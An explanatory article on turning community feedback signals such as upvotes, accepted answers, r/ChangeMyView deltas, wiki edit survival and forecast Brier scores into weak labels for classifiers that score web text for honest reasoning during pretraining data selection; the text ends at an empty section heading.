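# Community feedback signals as weak labels for classifiers of honest reasoning

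## Scoring web text for honest reasoning, and why community feedback is used

Community feedback signals are the traces that users leave on text as they use an online platform: an upvote on a comment, a tick beside an answer, an accuracy score on a forecast, an edit that later editors leave in place. Engineers can use these traces as weak labels, which are cheap, error-prone substitutes for an expert's judgement when training a classifier. With enough of them, an engineer can train a classifier to score web documents for habits of honest reasoning, such as citing evidence or admitting doubt. A developer of language models could then use the scores to choose documents for training a new model. Researchers have studied single steps of this process, but no published study appears to follow it from the original vote or mark to a trained model, so the case for it rests partly on inference.

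### The pretraining corpus and the filter

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) describes an open corpus of about three trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents, reduced from about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11. About four fifths of the tokens are from web pages; the rest are from code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. Commercial developers disclose far less about their corpora, so public knowledge of how companies choose text relies heavily on a few open projects.

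Filtering determines which crawled pages are used to train a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, describes a process that started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, symbol-heavy pages, very short pages and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team ran a small classifier over all of these using fastText, a very fast program that judges a text from its words and short word sequences. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by quality score. They could then drop pages in the low tiers and repeat those in the high tiers. In one example from the report, the bottom 40 per cent is removed and the top 5 per cent appears seven times.

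One way to train a classifier of this kind is to show it text that the developers like alongside ordinary web pages, as *Olmo 3* did. The other method has dominated since 2024, according to Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) in *propella-1*. A large language model scores a sample of documents, usually for "educational value", and engineers train a small classifier to reproduce those scores. They then run the small classifier on the whole corpus and keep the documents that score above a threshold.

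Using two models saves computing time. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a compact Hindi model, a large model labelled 320,000 documents and a smaller classifier labelled the rest. In *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, the sample was 500,000. Idahl and colleagues measured 10.3 hours on one high-end processor per million documents for their own annotator, a small language model with only four billion parameters. At that rate, one pass over the 9.7 billion pages of *Olmo 3* would take about 100,000 processor-hours. The smaller classifier is faster but less accurate. The one in *Gaperon* scored about 75 out of 100 on the labels it was meant to reproduce, using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

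### What a quality score leaves out

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" narrowly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and treats that usefulness as a proxy for benchmark results. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria they call "inherently ideological".

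Newer rubrics split the single score into parts. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) rates writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. *CuraWeb* (2026) rates nine dimensions, including logicality and reasoning, and Idahl and colleagues annotate 18 properties, including depth of reasoning and commercial bias. The last two rubrics come close to measuring honest reasoning but don't fully capture it. An article in favour of a diet can be well organised, dense with facts, free of advertising and logical, and still omit the one large trial with contrary results.

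A developer might care about that omission because it could affect the model's conduct as well as its skill. Pretraining text seems to shape a model's later dispositions, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) both report, though neither paper tried selecting documents for honest reasoning.

### Virtue, truth, popularity and polish

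Philosophers call the traits of a good thinker "epistemic virtues." *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on overconfidence in language models, follows Linda Zagzebski in describing one such trait, intellectual humility, as awareness of one's own cognitive limits together with modesty in stating beliefs. Because a classifier has access only to the text and not to the writer's mind, "epistemic virtue" here means a habit of honest reasoning that is visible in the text, such as citing evidence, matching confidence to the evidence, or treating opposing views fairly. A virtue classifier is a model that scores a document for one or more of these habits.

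Four invented forum posts show how such habits differ from other things that readers value. The posts are about whether a town's bridge will reopen by 1 June. In this example, it reopens on 20 May.

- *Careful and right:* "The April report has the deck 80 per cent done, and the last two stages each finished within a week of schedule. A late steel delivery could still upset that. I'd say 75 per cent."
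- *Careful and wrong:* "They missed both earlier dates, and nobody has booked the load test yet. There are more crews on site than in winter, which helps. I still think June is unlikely, maybe 30 per cent."
- *Careless and right:* "Obviously it'll be open. The people moaning about it have never built anything in their lives."
- *Polished and empty:* "Major infrastructure projects involve a complex balance of engineering, finance and community needs. Timelines may vary, but clear communication remains essential to a successful reopening."

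A good virtue classifier would give the first two posts similar, high scores even though one of the writers was wrong, because careful reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong answer. Both writers cite evidence, mention something on the other side and state a confidence that fits. The third post does none of this, yet it is the best forecast of the three on this one outcome, since "obviously" amounts to 100 per cent and the bridge did open. The writer's habit of certainty would hurt his forecasting record only over many questions, some of which he would get wrong.

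*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, which can be epistemically dishonest even if they are often correct, and honest even if they are sometimes wrong. It also cites a proof by Kalai and colleagues about tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. These tests penalise abstaining exactly as much as making something up, which pushes models towards confident guessing. A virtue classifier trained only on correctness would presumably develop a similar bias and give high scores to posts that sound like the third one.

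Popularity is also a separate matter. In a town tired of the detour, the third post might get the most votes because it gives people the answer they want. It might also be the most persuasive. A reader might change her mind because she checked the April report or because she doesn't want to be counted among the moaners, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

The fourth post makes no claim that could turn out false, but it is tidy, and tidiness alone can raise a classifier's score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three educational-value classifiers, and all three gave the rewritten text higher scores on average. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used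 classifier, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. With a pass mark of 3, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the documents, depending on the classifier, passed only after the rewrite. Some of the rewriting will have altered content by accident, so the exact figures are uncertain, but FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

### Three sources of labels

Training a virtue classifier requires an initial set of judgements, which can come from experts, a language model with a rubric, or the users of online platforms.

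In expert annotation, trained readers score documents using a written codebook. An expert can look up a citation, notice that the other side's best argument is missing, and distrust a page because it is too smooth. Such careful reading limits how many documents can be scored. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz collected human ratings for only 100 documents, each read by three master's students. Expert labels in such quantities can test a classifier, but they are too few to train one on the full variety of web text.

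A language model can apply a rubric to hundreds of thousands of documents. Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of their four qualities. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to turn those comparisons into ratings, then used it to score 260 billion tokens in the equivalent of 514 processor-hours. When the researchers picked documents with clear differences, GPT-3.5's judgements matched theirs more than 97 per cent of the time on three of the qualities and 92 per cent on facts and trivia. GPT-3.5 did better at comparing two texts than at grading one. In a trial with ten documents ranked for style, its agreement with the researchers' own order (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.79 when it compared documents and 0.61 when it graded them singly. The first test used easy cases and the second only ten documents, so both are weak evidence about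 harder judgements, such as whether an author has been fair to an opponent.

The model's leniency is clearer on harder material. In the Wikipedia experiment, students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a language model given the same instructions. This gap probably overstates the usual difference, because the researchers chose the documents whose classifier scores had risen most after rewriting. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports a related fault. Its model gave higher ratings to well-structured boilerplate code, probably because the general-purpose rubric treated conventionality as quality.

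Better rubrics and stronger models may fix much of this. But a model grading a page would still have only the page and its training to work from, and a rubric doesn't add information about whether the forecast came true or the suggested repair worked.

Community signals record such things with almost no extra labeling work, because users have already given the feedback. The Reddit portion of Dolma alone holds 377 million documents. Five signals matter most here.

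| Signal | Who gives it | To what | After what delay | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution score | The forecasting platform, by formula | A forecast, sometimes with a written rationale | Days to years, once the outcome is known | How close was the stated probability to what happened? |
| Upvote | Any reader with an account | A post, comment or answer | Minutes to days, mostly | Did readers approve of this? |
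| Accepted-answer mark | The person who asked the question | One answer among several | Often hours or days | Did this answer satisfy the asker? |
| Delta | A user of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum | A comment | Often within the same discussion | Did this comment change that user's view? |
| Edit survival | Later editors of a wiki page, often by leaving the text alone | The words that an edit added | Days to years | Have later editors kept this? |

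The resolution score depends on an event in the world, while the other four signals depend on what people did after reading. Those people may know things that aren't in the text. For example, the asker has tried the answer, and a later editor may own the book that the page cites. But none of the five questions is about reasoning, and each signal also has confounders, which are properties other than virtue that raise or lower it, such as length or agreement with the majority. Nearly all web pages are also outside the platforms that collect these signals, so the scheme needs a classifier that can learn from forum posts and wiki edits what to look for in pages nobody has voted on.

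### Votes in existing corpora

Developers have used votes to select pretraining text since at least 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted pages that people had already filtered, and thought that filtering a full web scrape by hand would be "exceptionally expensive". They collected every outbound link on Reddit with at least 3 karma, Reddit's running score of votes. The 45 million links yielded WebText, a corpus of slightly over 8 million documents. *WebText Background*, a page from OpenWebText2, a later project to rebuild the corpus, credits Reddit with "decentralized curation by design", but Radford and colleagues took karma only as a hint that users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

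WebText applied its threshold of 3 votes to Reddit posts that linked to outside pages. Dolma applied the same threshold to Reddit comments themselves, dropping any with fewer than 3 votes, counted as upvotes minus downvotes. Soldaini and colleagues explained that low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread and among content likely to set off emotionally charged exchanges. The second reason has some bearing on how people argue, but the first is largely about a comment's position. A careful reply at the bottom of a long thread would be dropped because few people scrolled down to it. For code, Dolma also used a rule that excluded GitHub repositories with few or no stars, which users give to show approval.

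The open corpora that followed rely less on explicit thresholds of this kind. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, as five subsets of a later Dolma release, none of them Reddit, and web pages that a fastText classifier ranked in the top 10 per cent. The main mix in *Olmo 3* has no separate Reddit source either, but a short later stage of training does use Reddit. For that stage, the developers picked academically relevant forums and had a language model turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which make up about 6 per cent of the stage's 100 billion tokens.

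Forum users still indirectly influence the main mix. The quality classifier for its web pages follows the method of an earlier corpus, DCLM. Its good examples include ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", along with synthetic instructions and conversations with chatbots. The classifier now ranks a page higher if it resembles these examples, whether or not anyone voted for the page.

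## Turning a vote, a mark or a score into a training label

To turn a comment with 40 upvotes into a training example, an engineer has to decide what text the votes apply to, what to compare them with, and which texts will serve as bad examples. Different decisions can produce very different classifiers from the same votes. The methods in use come from research on popularity, helpfulness and user satisfaction, so applying them to honest reasoning is an extrapolation.

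### The unit and the comparison

A label can apply to a document, a passage or an author. The simplest choice is to label the text that users judged, which for an upvote or a delta is one comment. If an engineer splits a long answer into passages and gives each one the answer's score, a careless passage gets the same label as a careful one.

Labelling authors averages out luck over many texts, which helps where a single outcome is weak evidence, as with the bridge forecasts. But a writer's hasty posts then get the same label as her best ones, and the classifier may learn to recognise her favourite topics. An author's reputation is also a poor guide to how a particular comment will do. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) ranked participants in Reddit discussions by how many successful comments they had written before. The top-ranked participant wrote the highest-scoring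 comment in 9.3 per cent of discussions on r/AskScience and in only 0.3 per cent on r/politics.

Raw vote totals depend heavily on how many people saw the thread. A score of 40 is poor in a thread where the typical comment gets 200 and excellent in one where it gets two. Engineers therefore normalise each total by converting it into a rank or percentile within its thread or question. Jaech and colleagues narrowed the comparison further by ranking ten consecutive comments from one thread, so that topic and timing were nearly the same. *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions* (2016) describes an even tighter design from earlier work, which compares two almost identical tweets that one author posted within a short period.

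Normalising within threads also removes real differences between them. A thread in which everyone cites sources will have just as many low-ranked comments as one in which nobody does, even though the worst comment in the first may be better than the best in the second.

The engineer can then apply a threshold or form pairs. With a threshold, the top quarter of each thread might become positive examples and the bottom quarter negative ones, with the middle left out. With pairs, the model scores each text, and training raises the score of the preferred text relative to the other. In the usual version, the first text's score minus the second's determines the predicted chance that readers preferred the first. A difference of 0 means 50 per cent and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. The trained model can score a single document, but it has learned only from differences within threads, so comparing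 its scores across unrelated subjects requires assuming that the scale is the same everywhere.

### Pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues compiled the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as baking, law and physics. Stanford NLP's follow-up, SHP-2, has more than a million entries and adds material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

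Each SHP pair consists of two direct replies to the same post. A reply counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but has a higher score (1 plus upvotes minus downvotes). The numbered selection rules on the dataset's page reverse the time condition, but the page's introduction and the data fields make the intended rule clear.

The time condition is there because early replies have longer to collect votes. Suppose a post gets a reply at 9:00 that ends up with 90 points, another at 10:00 that gets 30, and a third at noon that gets 45. The 9:00 reply's lead over the other two could be due to its head start, so the creators would discard those two pairs. They would keep only the pair that ranks the noon reply above the 10:00 reply, since the noon reply scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

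Further conditions remove doubtful cases. The post must be a text post from before 2023 that has a score of at least 10, contains no adult content and was never edited by its author. Each reply must have a score of at least 2. The creators excluded replies by moderators, deleted users and the post's author. They collected at most 50 comments per post, so a single post can yield up to 1,225 pairs.

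Comparing replies to one post holds the topic and forum constant, and the time condition removes the advantage an earlier reply gets from being visible for longer. The rule doesn't control for length, tone or agreement with readers' opinions. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that visible scores influence later votes.

Under this rule, the preferred reply is always the later one, so the first reply to a post can lose a comparison but never win one. A classifier could therefore give higher scores to replies with phrases typical of latecomers, such as "as others have said". Using only pairs posted within a few minutes of each other would reduce this problem but leave fewer pairs.

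Timing affects a comment's score, but it's far from decisive. Using only timing and the structure of replies, Jaech and colleagues picked the top comment from their lists of ten in 22 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the forum, compared with 15 to 19 per cent for random picks. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) also reports that posting early doesn't guarantee a high score on Reddit.

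### Choosing negatives

Comments that readers voted down could serve as negative examples, but they are scarce. Jaech and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of Reddit comments scored below 1, while slightly more than half had exactly 1, the starting score.

The choice of negative examples also affects what a classifier can learn. Jaech and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of the task, all with a chance accuracy of 50 per cent. Separating comments with positive scores from those with negative scores was fairly easy, with an average accuracy of 79.6 per cent over six forums. Separating high scores from middling ones was much harder, with an average of 61.7 per cent. Accuracy also differed greatly between forums. On the first task, it was 95.5 per cent for r/politics and 44.5 per cent for r/AskScience.

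Downvoted comments in a political forum are probably easy to spot because many are hostile or on the unpopular side. A classifier trained with them as negatives might learn to detect politeness or agreement with the local consensus, and very little about evidence. Better negatives for a virtue classifier would be comments that readers of the same thread saw and passed over, though it is hard to find out which comments they saw.

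### Texts without votes

A comment may have no votes because it bored its readers or because nobody read it. Statisticians treat such data as positive and unlabelled, meaning that some texts have a mark of approval and the rest are an unknown mixture of good and bad. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the methods for learning from data of this kind.

In the easiest case, every good text has the same chance, *c*, of receiving a mark, and bad texts never receive one. The chance that a text has a mark is then *c* times the chance that it is good. If *c* is 0.25, a text with an 80 per cent chance of being good has a 20 per cent chance of a mark, and one with a 40 per cent chance has a 10 per cent chance. An engineer can treat every unmarked text as bad, train an ordinary classifier, and still rank the texts correctly. Dividing the classifier's outputs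 by *c* recovers the probability that each text is good.

On a forum, however, some good texts are much more likely to get a mark than others. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that the marked examples may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously good. If the chance of a mark rises only with how clearly good a text is, ranking texts by their chance of a mark still ranks them by their chance of being good, as Bekker and Davis show. The ranking can be wrong when the chance of a mark depends on something else, such as visibility. Suppose a reply deep in a thread has a 90 per cent chance of being good, but only 5 per cent of good replies at that depth get a mark. Its chance of a mark is 4.5 per cent. A mediocre reply near the top, with a 40 per cent chance of being good and a 50 per cent chance of a mark if it is,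 has a 20 per cent chance of a mark and so ranks higher.

A classifier that takes only the text as input has no information about where a comment stood on the page, so some of the label error caused by position will act as random noise. But careful replies may take longer to write and so arrive later, when fewer people are reading. In that case the classifier would learn to give careful replies lower scores.

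The remedy is to estimate each text's chance of getting a mark and correct for it. For a forum comment, the estimate could use its depth in the thread, when it was posted and the thread's traffic. According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), correction is impossible if the chance depends on something missing from the data.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of correction for chatbot answers in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Their method assumes that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in a situation where she would copy something. It estimates the probabilities of both conditions together, so that an uncopied answer can count partly as a good one. To imitate missing feedback, the researchers hid some of the positive ratings in three datasets with known ratings.

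Treating every unmarked answer as bad gave poor predictions of the true ratings. On the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, R², the share of variation that a model explains, was 0.15 with this approach and 0.52 with the correction. The correction's advantage fell from about 0.65 when only a tenth of the good answers had a mark to about 0.10 when nine tenths did. The researchers simulated the missing feedback, so the method might do less well on real data.

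These methods also assume that every marked text is good, which causes trouble for a virtue classifier. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as an exception. Forum readers also upvote careless posts on purpose, because they find them funny or agree with them.

### Length

Length can mislead a classifier even when every text has plenty of votes. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets in which people or a language model had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. The chosen answers were longer on average in all four. A rule that picked the longer answer agreed with the choice between 52 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, a rule based on how many numbers each answer contained did better, agreeing with the choice in 72 per cent of the cases where it picked an answer.

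A classifier trained on community votes could easily use length as a shortcut. To prevent this, an engineer can pair texts of similar length, for example within 10 per cent of each other. Strict matching may also remove some of the signal of honest reasoning, since citing a source and answering an objection both take words. The engineer can estimate this loss by training one classifier with matching and one without, then comparing both against expert scores.

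### Random and systematic errors

Many labels will still be wrong. The harm depends less on how many are wrong than on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose that each label is wrong with the same probability, *e*, whatever the text. If *p* is the chance that a text is truly careful, the chance that it has a positive label is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. With *e* at 0.3, a text with *p* = 0.9 has a 66 per cent chance of a positive label, and a text with *p* = 0.2 has a 38 per cent chance. The errors multiply the gap between the two texts by 1 − 2*e*, reducing it from 0.7 to 0.28, but as long as *e* is below 0.5, ranking texts by their chance of a positive label gives the same order as ranking them by *p*.

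If careful and careless texts are equally common, the correlation between a classifier's score and the label shrinks by the same factor, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2. If they aren't equally common, it shrinks somewhat more. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.5 takes roughly six times as many labels, which is affordable when labels cost almost nothing.

*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (Haddad, 2022) proves that, for certain measures of error, the difference between two models is also multiplied by exactly 1 − 2*e*, so the better model still has the lower measured error. The proof requires the label error rate *e* to be the same for every search query, which here would mean every thread.

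It also excludes the logistic loss, a very common measure of error in training, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. So when some labels are wrong, a model that ranks every text correctly but gives extreme scores can look worse than one that gives cautious scores at random. Haddad proposes a version with a capped penalty.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests how well a model learns to recognise the better of two answers when some of its training labels are replaced with random ones. With half of the labels replaced, the model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing gives 0.5. With all of them replaced, it scored 0.532.

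Systematic errors differ from random ones. In a hypothetical forum, careful reasoning and agreement with the majority are independent, and the four possible kinds of post are equally common. Readers reward careful reasoning, but they reward agreement more. The table compares the resulting labels with labels that have purely random errors at a rate of 0.4.

| Kind of post | Chance of a positive label, random errors | Chance of a positive label, readers favour agreement |
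|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the majority | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Careful, dissenting | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Careless, with the majority | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Careless, dissenting | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both sets of labels identify careful reasoning correctly 60 per cent of the time. With random errors, a learner that estimates every probability in the table exactly ranks all careful posts above all careless ones. With the readers' labels, the same learner ranks careless agreement (0.6) above careful dissent (0.4). More data doesn't correct this ranking, because it only makes the estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 more precise.

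If a developer then kept the top half of the posts, they would keep every post that agrees with the majority and none that dissent. Half of the kept posts would be careful, the same share as before filtering.

The readers' labels do contain information about care. Among dissenting posts, and likewise among majority posts, the careful ones are 20 percentage points more likely to have a positive label. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula that recovers the true chance for a text if the error rates for that kind of text are known:

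true chance = (chance of a positive label − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

For careful dissent, the false-positive rate among dissenting posts is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 0.6, so the result is (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 1, which is correct. For careless agreement, the two rates are swapped, so the result is (0.6 − 0.6) ÷ 0.2 = 0, which is also correct.

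But the formula is sensitive to mistakes in the rates. If the engineer put the false-positive rate among majority posts at 0.5 instead of 0.6, a careless majority post would seem to have a 33 per cent chance of being careful. Menon and colleagues also describe conditions under which the ranking stays accurate without correction. Roughly, the errors have to be concentrated among borderline texts, as when readers struggle with hard cases. Errors that depend on the writer's opinion don't meet that condition.

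The votes alone generally don't reveal the error rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CleanRM* about feedback whose reliability varies from text to text. They add a small set of trusted labels, for example from an expert audit, to estimate how often the feedback is wrong for different kinds of text. They report that this works better than methods that assume the same error rate for every text. For a virtue classifier, the trusted set would need to include careful dissent and careless agreement, because those are where votes mislead.

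Without such a correction, adding weak labels can make a model worse. Hauptvogel and colleagues started with 2,419 answer pairs from UltraFeedback with their original labels, then added pairs labelled by simple rules about features such as length. Adding the 1,890 pairs whose new labels seemed most certain raised the model's F1 score from about 61 to 63.4, but adding 21,242 pairs lowered it to 59.3.

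### Training, and testing on new communities

The classifier's training input should include only information that will be available on an ordinary web page. The engineer has to remove usernames, vote counts and remarks that reveal the label, such as "Edit: thanks for all the upvotes".

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making only a few passes through the SHP data, because the same comment appears in many pairs and a model can memorise it. They also suggest using only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, and at most five pairs from each post. On the cooking forum r/AskCulinary, this smaller training set gave higher accuracy on pairs whose scores were fairly close. A model trained on all 18 forums picked the preferred reply 72 to 73 per cent of the time overall, and between 65 and 80 per cent on individual forums. These figures measure agreement with Reddit's voters, so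 a model could score higher by learning the voters' biases.

How the data is split into training and test sets determines what a classifier's accuracy means. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept all pairs from a post in the same set, but every forum appears in both sets, so a high score could reflect knowledge of what each forum's users like. They warn that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, for instance if it learns from r/AskCulinary and then judges answers about cars. Jaech and colleagues also found that the features that mattered differed between forums. Adding text features to timing improved their model's choice of top comment in four forums but worsened it in r/AskMen and r/WorldNews.

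A stricter test leaves out whole communities. With SHP, an engineer could train on 17 forums, test on the eighteenth, and repeat until each forum has been tested once. Authors who post in several forums should appear on only one side of the split, or the classifier may succeed by recognising them. A sharp fall in accuracy on the new forum would suggest that the classifier had learned tastes specific to the training forums. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because readers in all 18 forums may prefer long or confident answers.

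## Forecast resolution scores

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, users state probabilities for future events, for example that a prime minister will leave office before a certain date. Many also write a short rationale for the number. Once the question resolves, an engineer can use the forecast's resolution score as a label for the rationale. The score doesn't depend on what the rationale says, so the label is informative only to the extent that better reasoning leads to more accurate forecasts.

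### The Brier and log scores

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the bridge example, the bridge reopened in time, so the forecasts of 75, 30 and 100 per cent score 0.06, 0.49 and 0. Some versions of the formula add the squared differences for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.

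The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The three bridge forecasts would score 0.29, 1.20 and 0, the same order as under the Brier rule. The two rules differ most over confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99 per cent scores 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the log rule, while a forecast of 100 per cent scores 1 and infinity respectively. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, notes that a forecaster's total may never recover from one such mistake. In training data, a few of these scores could likewise outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, so the Brier score is the safer label.

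Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score, this follows from a little algebra. A forecaster who believes that the chance is *q* and states *p* expects a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would not be proper, because someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent would expect a score of 0.42 if she stated 70 per cent and a better score, 0.30, if she stated 100 per cent.

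A proper score therefore gives forecasters a reason to be honest about their confidence. Over many questions, forecasters with badly founded beliefs will also tend to score worse, although the score can't make a belief well founded.

### Difficulty and timing

The term *q*(1 − *q*) also makes raw scores hard to compare. Even a forecaster who knows the exact chance expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin flip and about 0.05 on an event with a 95 per cent chance, so someone who answers only easy questions will look skilled.

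Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, standardised Brier scores within each question by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered it and dividing by the standard deviation.

Standardising scores doesn't account for when a forecast was made. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 95 per cent in a question's final week, and a newcomer repeats that number. If the event happens, her Brier score of 0.0025 will be far better than those of people who answered months earlier, when the outcome was less certain. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's at that moment, defined as the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. It subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's, so the newcomer would get zero.

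The measure used for authors covers a whole season of forecasting. It averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of each question, standardises the result within the question, and then averages across questions. Daily scoring rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date, a good habit that isn't visible in a single rationale.

### Luck, and the choice between labelling rationales and authors

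None of these adjustments removes luck. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.9.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens (70% of occasions) | Brier score if it doesn't (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecast has the worse expected score but gets the better actual score 70 per cent of the time, so a label based on this one question is more likely to be wrong than right.

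The difference between the two scores averages 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The average difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 84 independent questions. After ten questions, the overconfident forecaster is still ahead 15 per cent of the time and tied 23 per cent of the time.

The number of questions needed is 16*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *d*², where *d* is the size of the second forecaster's error. If he said 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would take 336 questions to detect his error. Real questions are often related, as when five questions about a war all depend on one ceasefire, so the number needed may be higher than the formula gives.

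Luck becomes a bias if the engineer forms pairs, as in the SHP dataset of Reddit comments. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 per cent while another says 90. Labelling the rationale with the better Brier score as "preferred" would favour the overconfident forecaster in 70 per cent of such pairs, and more data would strengthen that preference. A classifier trained to predict the size of the score difference doesn't have this problem, because the overconfident forecast scores only 0.08 better when the event happens and 0.32 worse when it doesn't.

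The other way to reduce the effect of luck is to label authors by their average score over many questions. This has the drawbacks already described for author labels, and most authors have also made too few forecasts for luck to average out. In the data that Zong and colleagues used, only 8 per cent of forecasters had made more than 50 forecasts with rationales, and the others averaged about ten.

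Researchers testing language models can grade the reasoning itself. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting evaluation, reports Brier and log scores separately from measures of reasoning and evidence, such as the recall of key events.

### Recognising skilled forecasters by their language

In an early study, Zong and colleagues tested whether forecasters' skill can be predicted from their writing. They collected 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open that had closed by April 2019. They kept English rationales that had at least about ten words and weren't mostly quotation, and excluded users with fewer than five such rationales. This left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people. They ranked these forecasters by standardised Brier score and trained classifiers to separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, using all of each person's rationales together.

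The table gives the accuracy of two of these classifiers, where guessing would give 50%. One used counts of words and word pairs, and the other used BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Forecasters in each group | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 69.5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| BERT | 74.5 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 65.1 |

Accuracy falls in the larger groups because they include more people from the middle of the ranking. With 1,000 people in each group, the task covers nearly everyone, and BERT is barely more accurate than word counts.

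The top 500 forecasters wrote more than the bottom 500, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks per rationale compared with 47. They used more numbers and nouns, quoted outside sources more often, and referred more to the past. Their language was less emotional, harder to read, and more uncertain. Most of these differences fit well with honest reasoning.

The classifier may also have learned the less useful skill of recognising people who tended to answer "no". Among three-word phrases, those that counted most in a forecaster's favour included "according to" and "based on the", but also "there is no", "it seems unlikely" and "they won't". Those that counted against included "there will be" and "will continue to". Zong and colleagues interpret some of the favoured phrases as signs of uncertainty. But if most of the questions resolved "no", recognising people who tended to answer that way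 could have helped the classifier do well, even with scores standardised within questions.

A further test used only each person's first rationale. Of the 100 people whom the BERT classifier ranked highest, 67 per cent were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the Brier score of that first forecast gave 62 per cent. So, with a classifier trained on many people's records, one short rationale could predict a person's forecasting skill slightly better than the score of the same forecast.

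Zong and colleagues also studied individual forecasts, using 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. They compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones. BERT distinguished the two 64 to 71 per cent of the time on companies and years absent from its training data. The more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements, the reverse of the finding on Good Judgment Open.

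They suggest that skilled people express more uncertainty in general, while anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. The analysts' averages support this, but only weakly, because there were only 19 analysts. If this explanation is correct, a classifier would learn to reward hedged language if trained on labels for authors, but confidence if trained on labels for single texts.

### Sixty markers of reasoning

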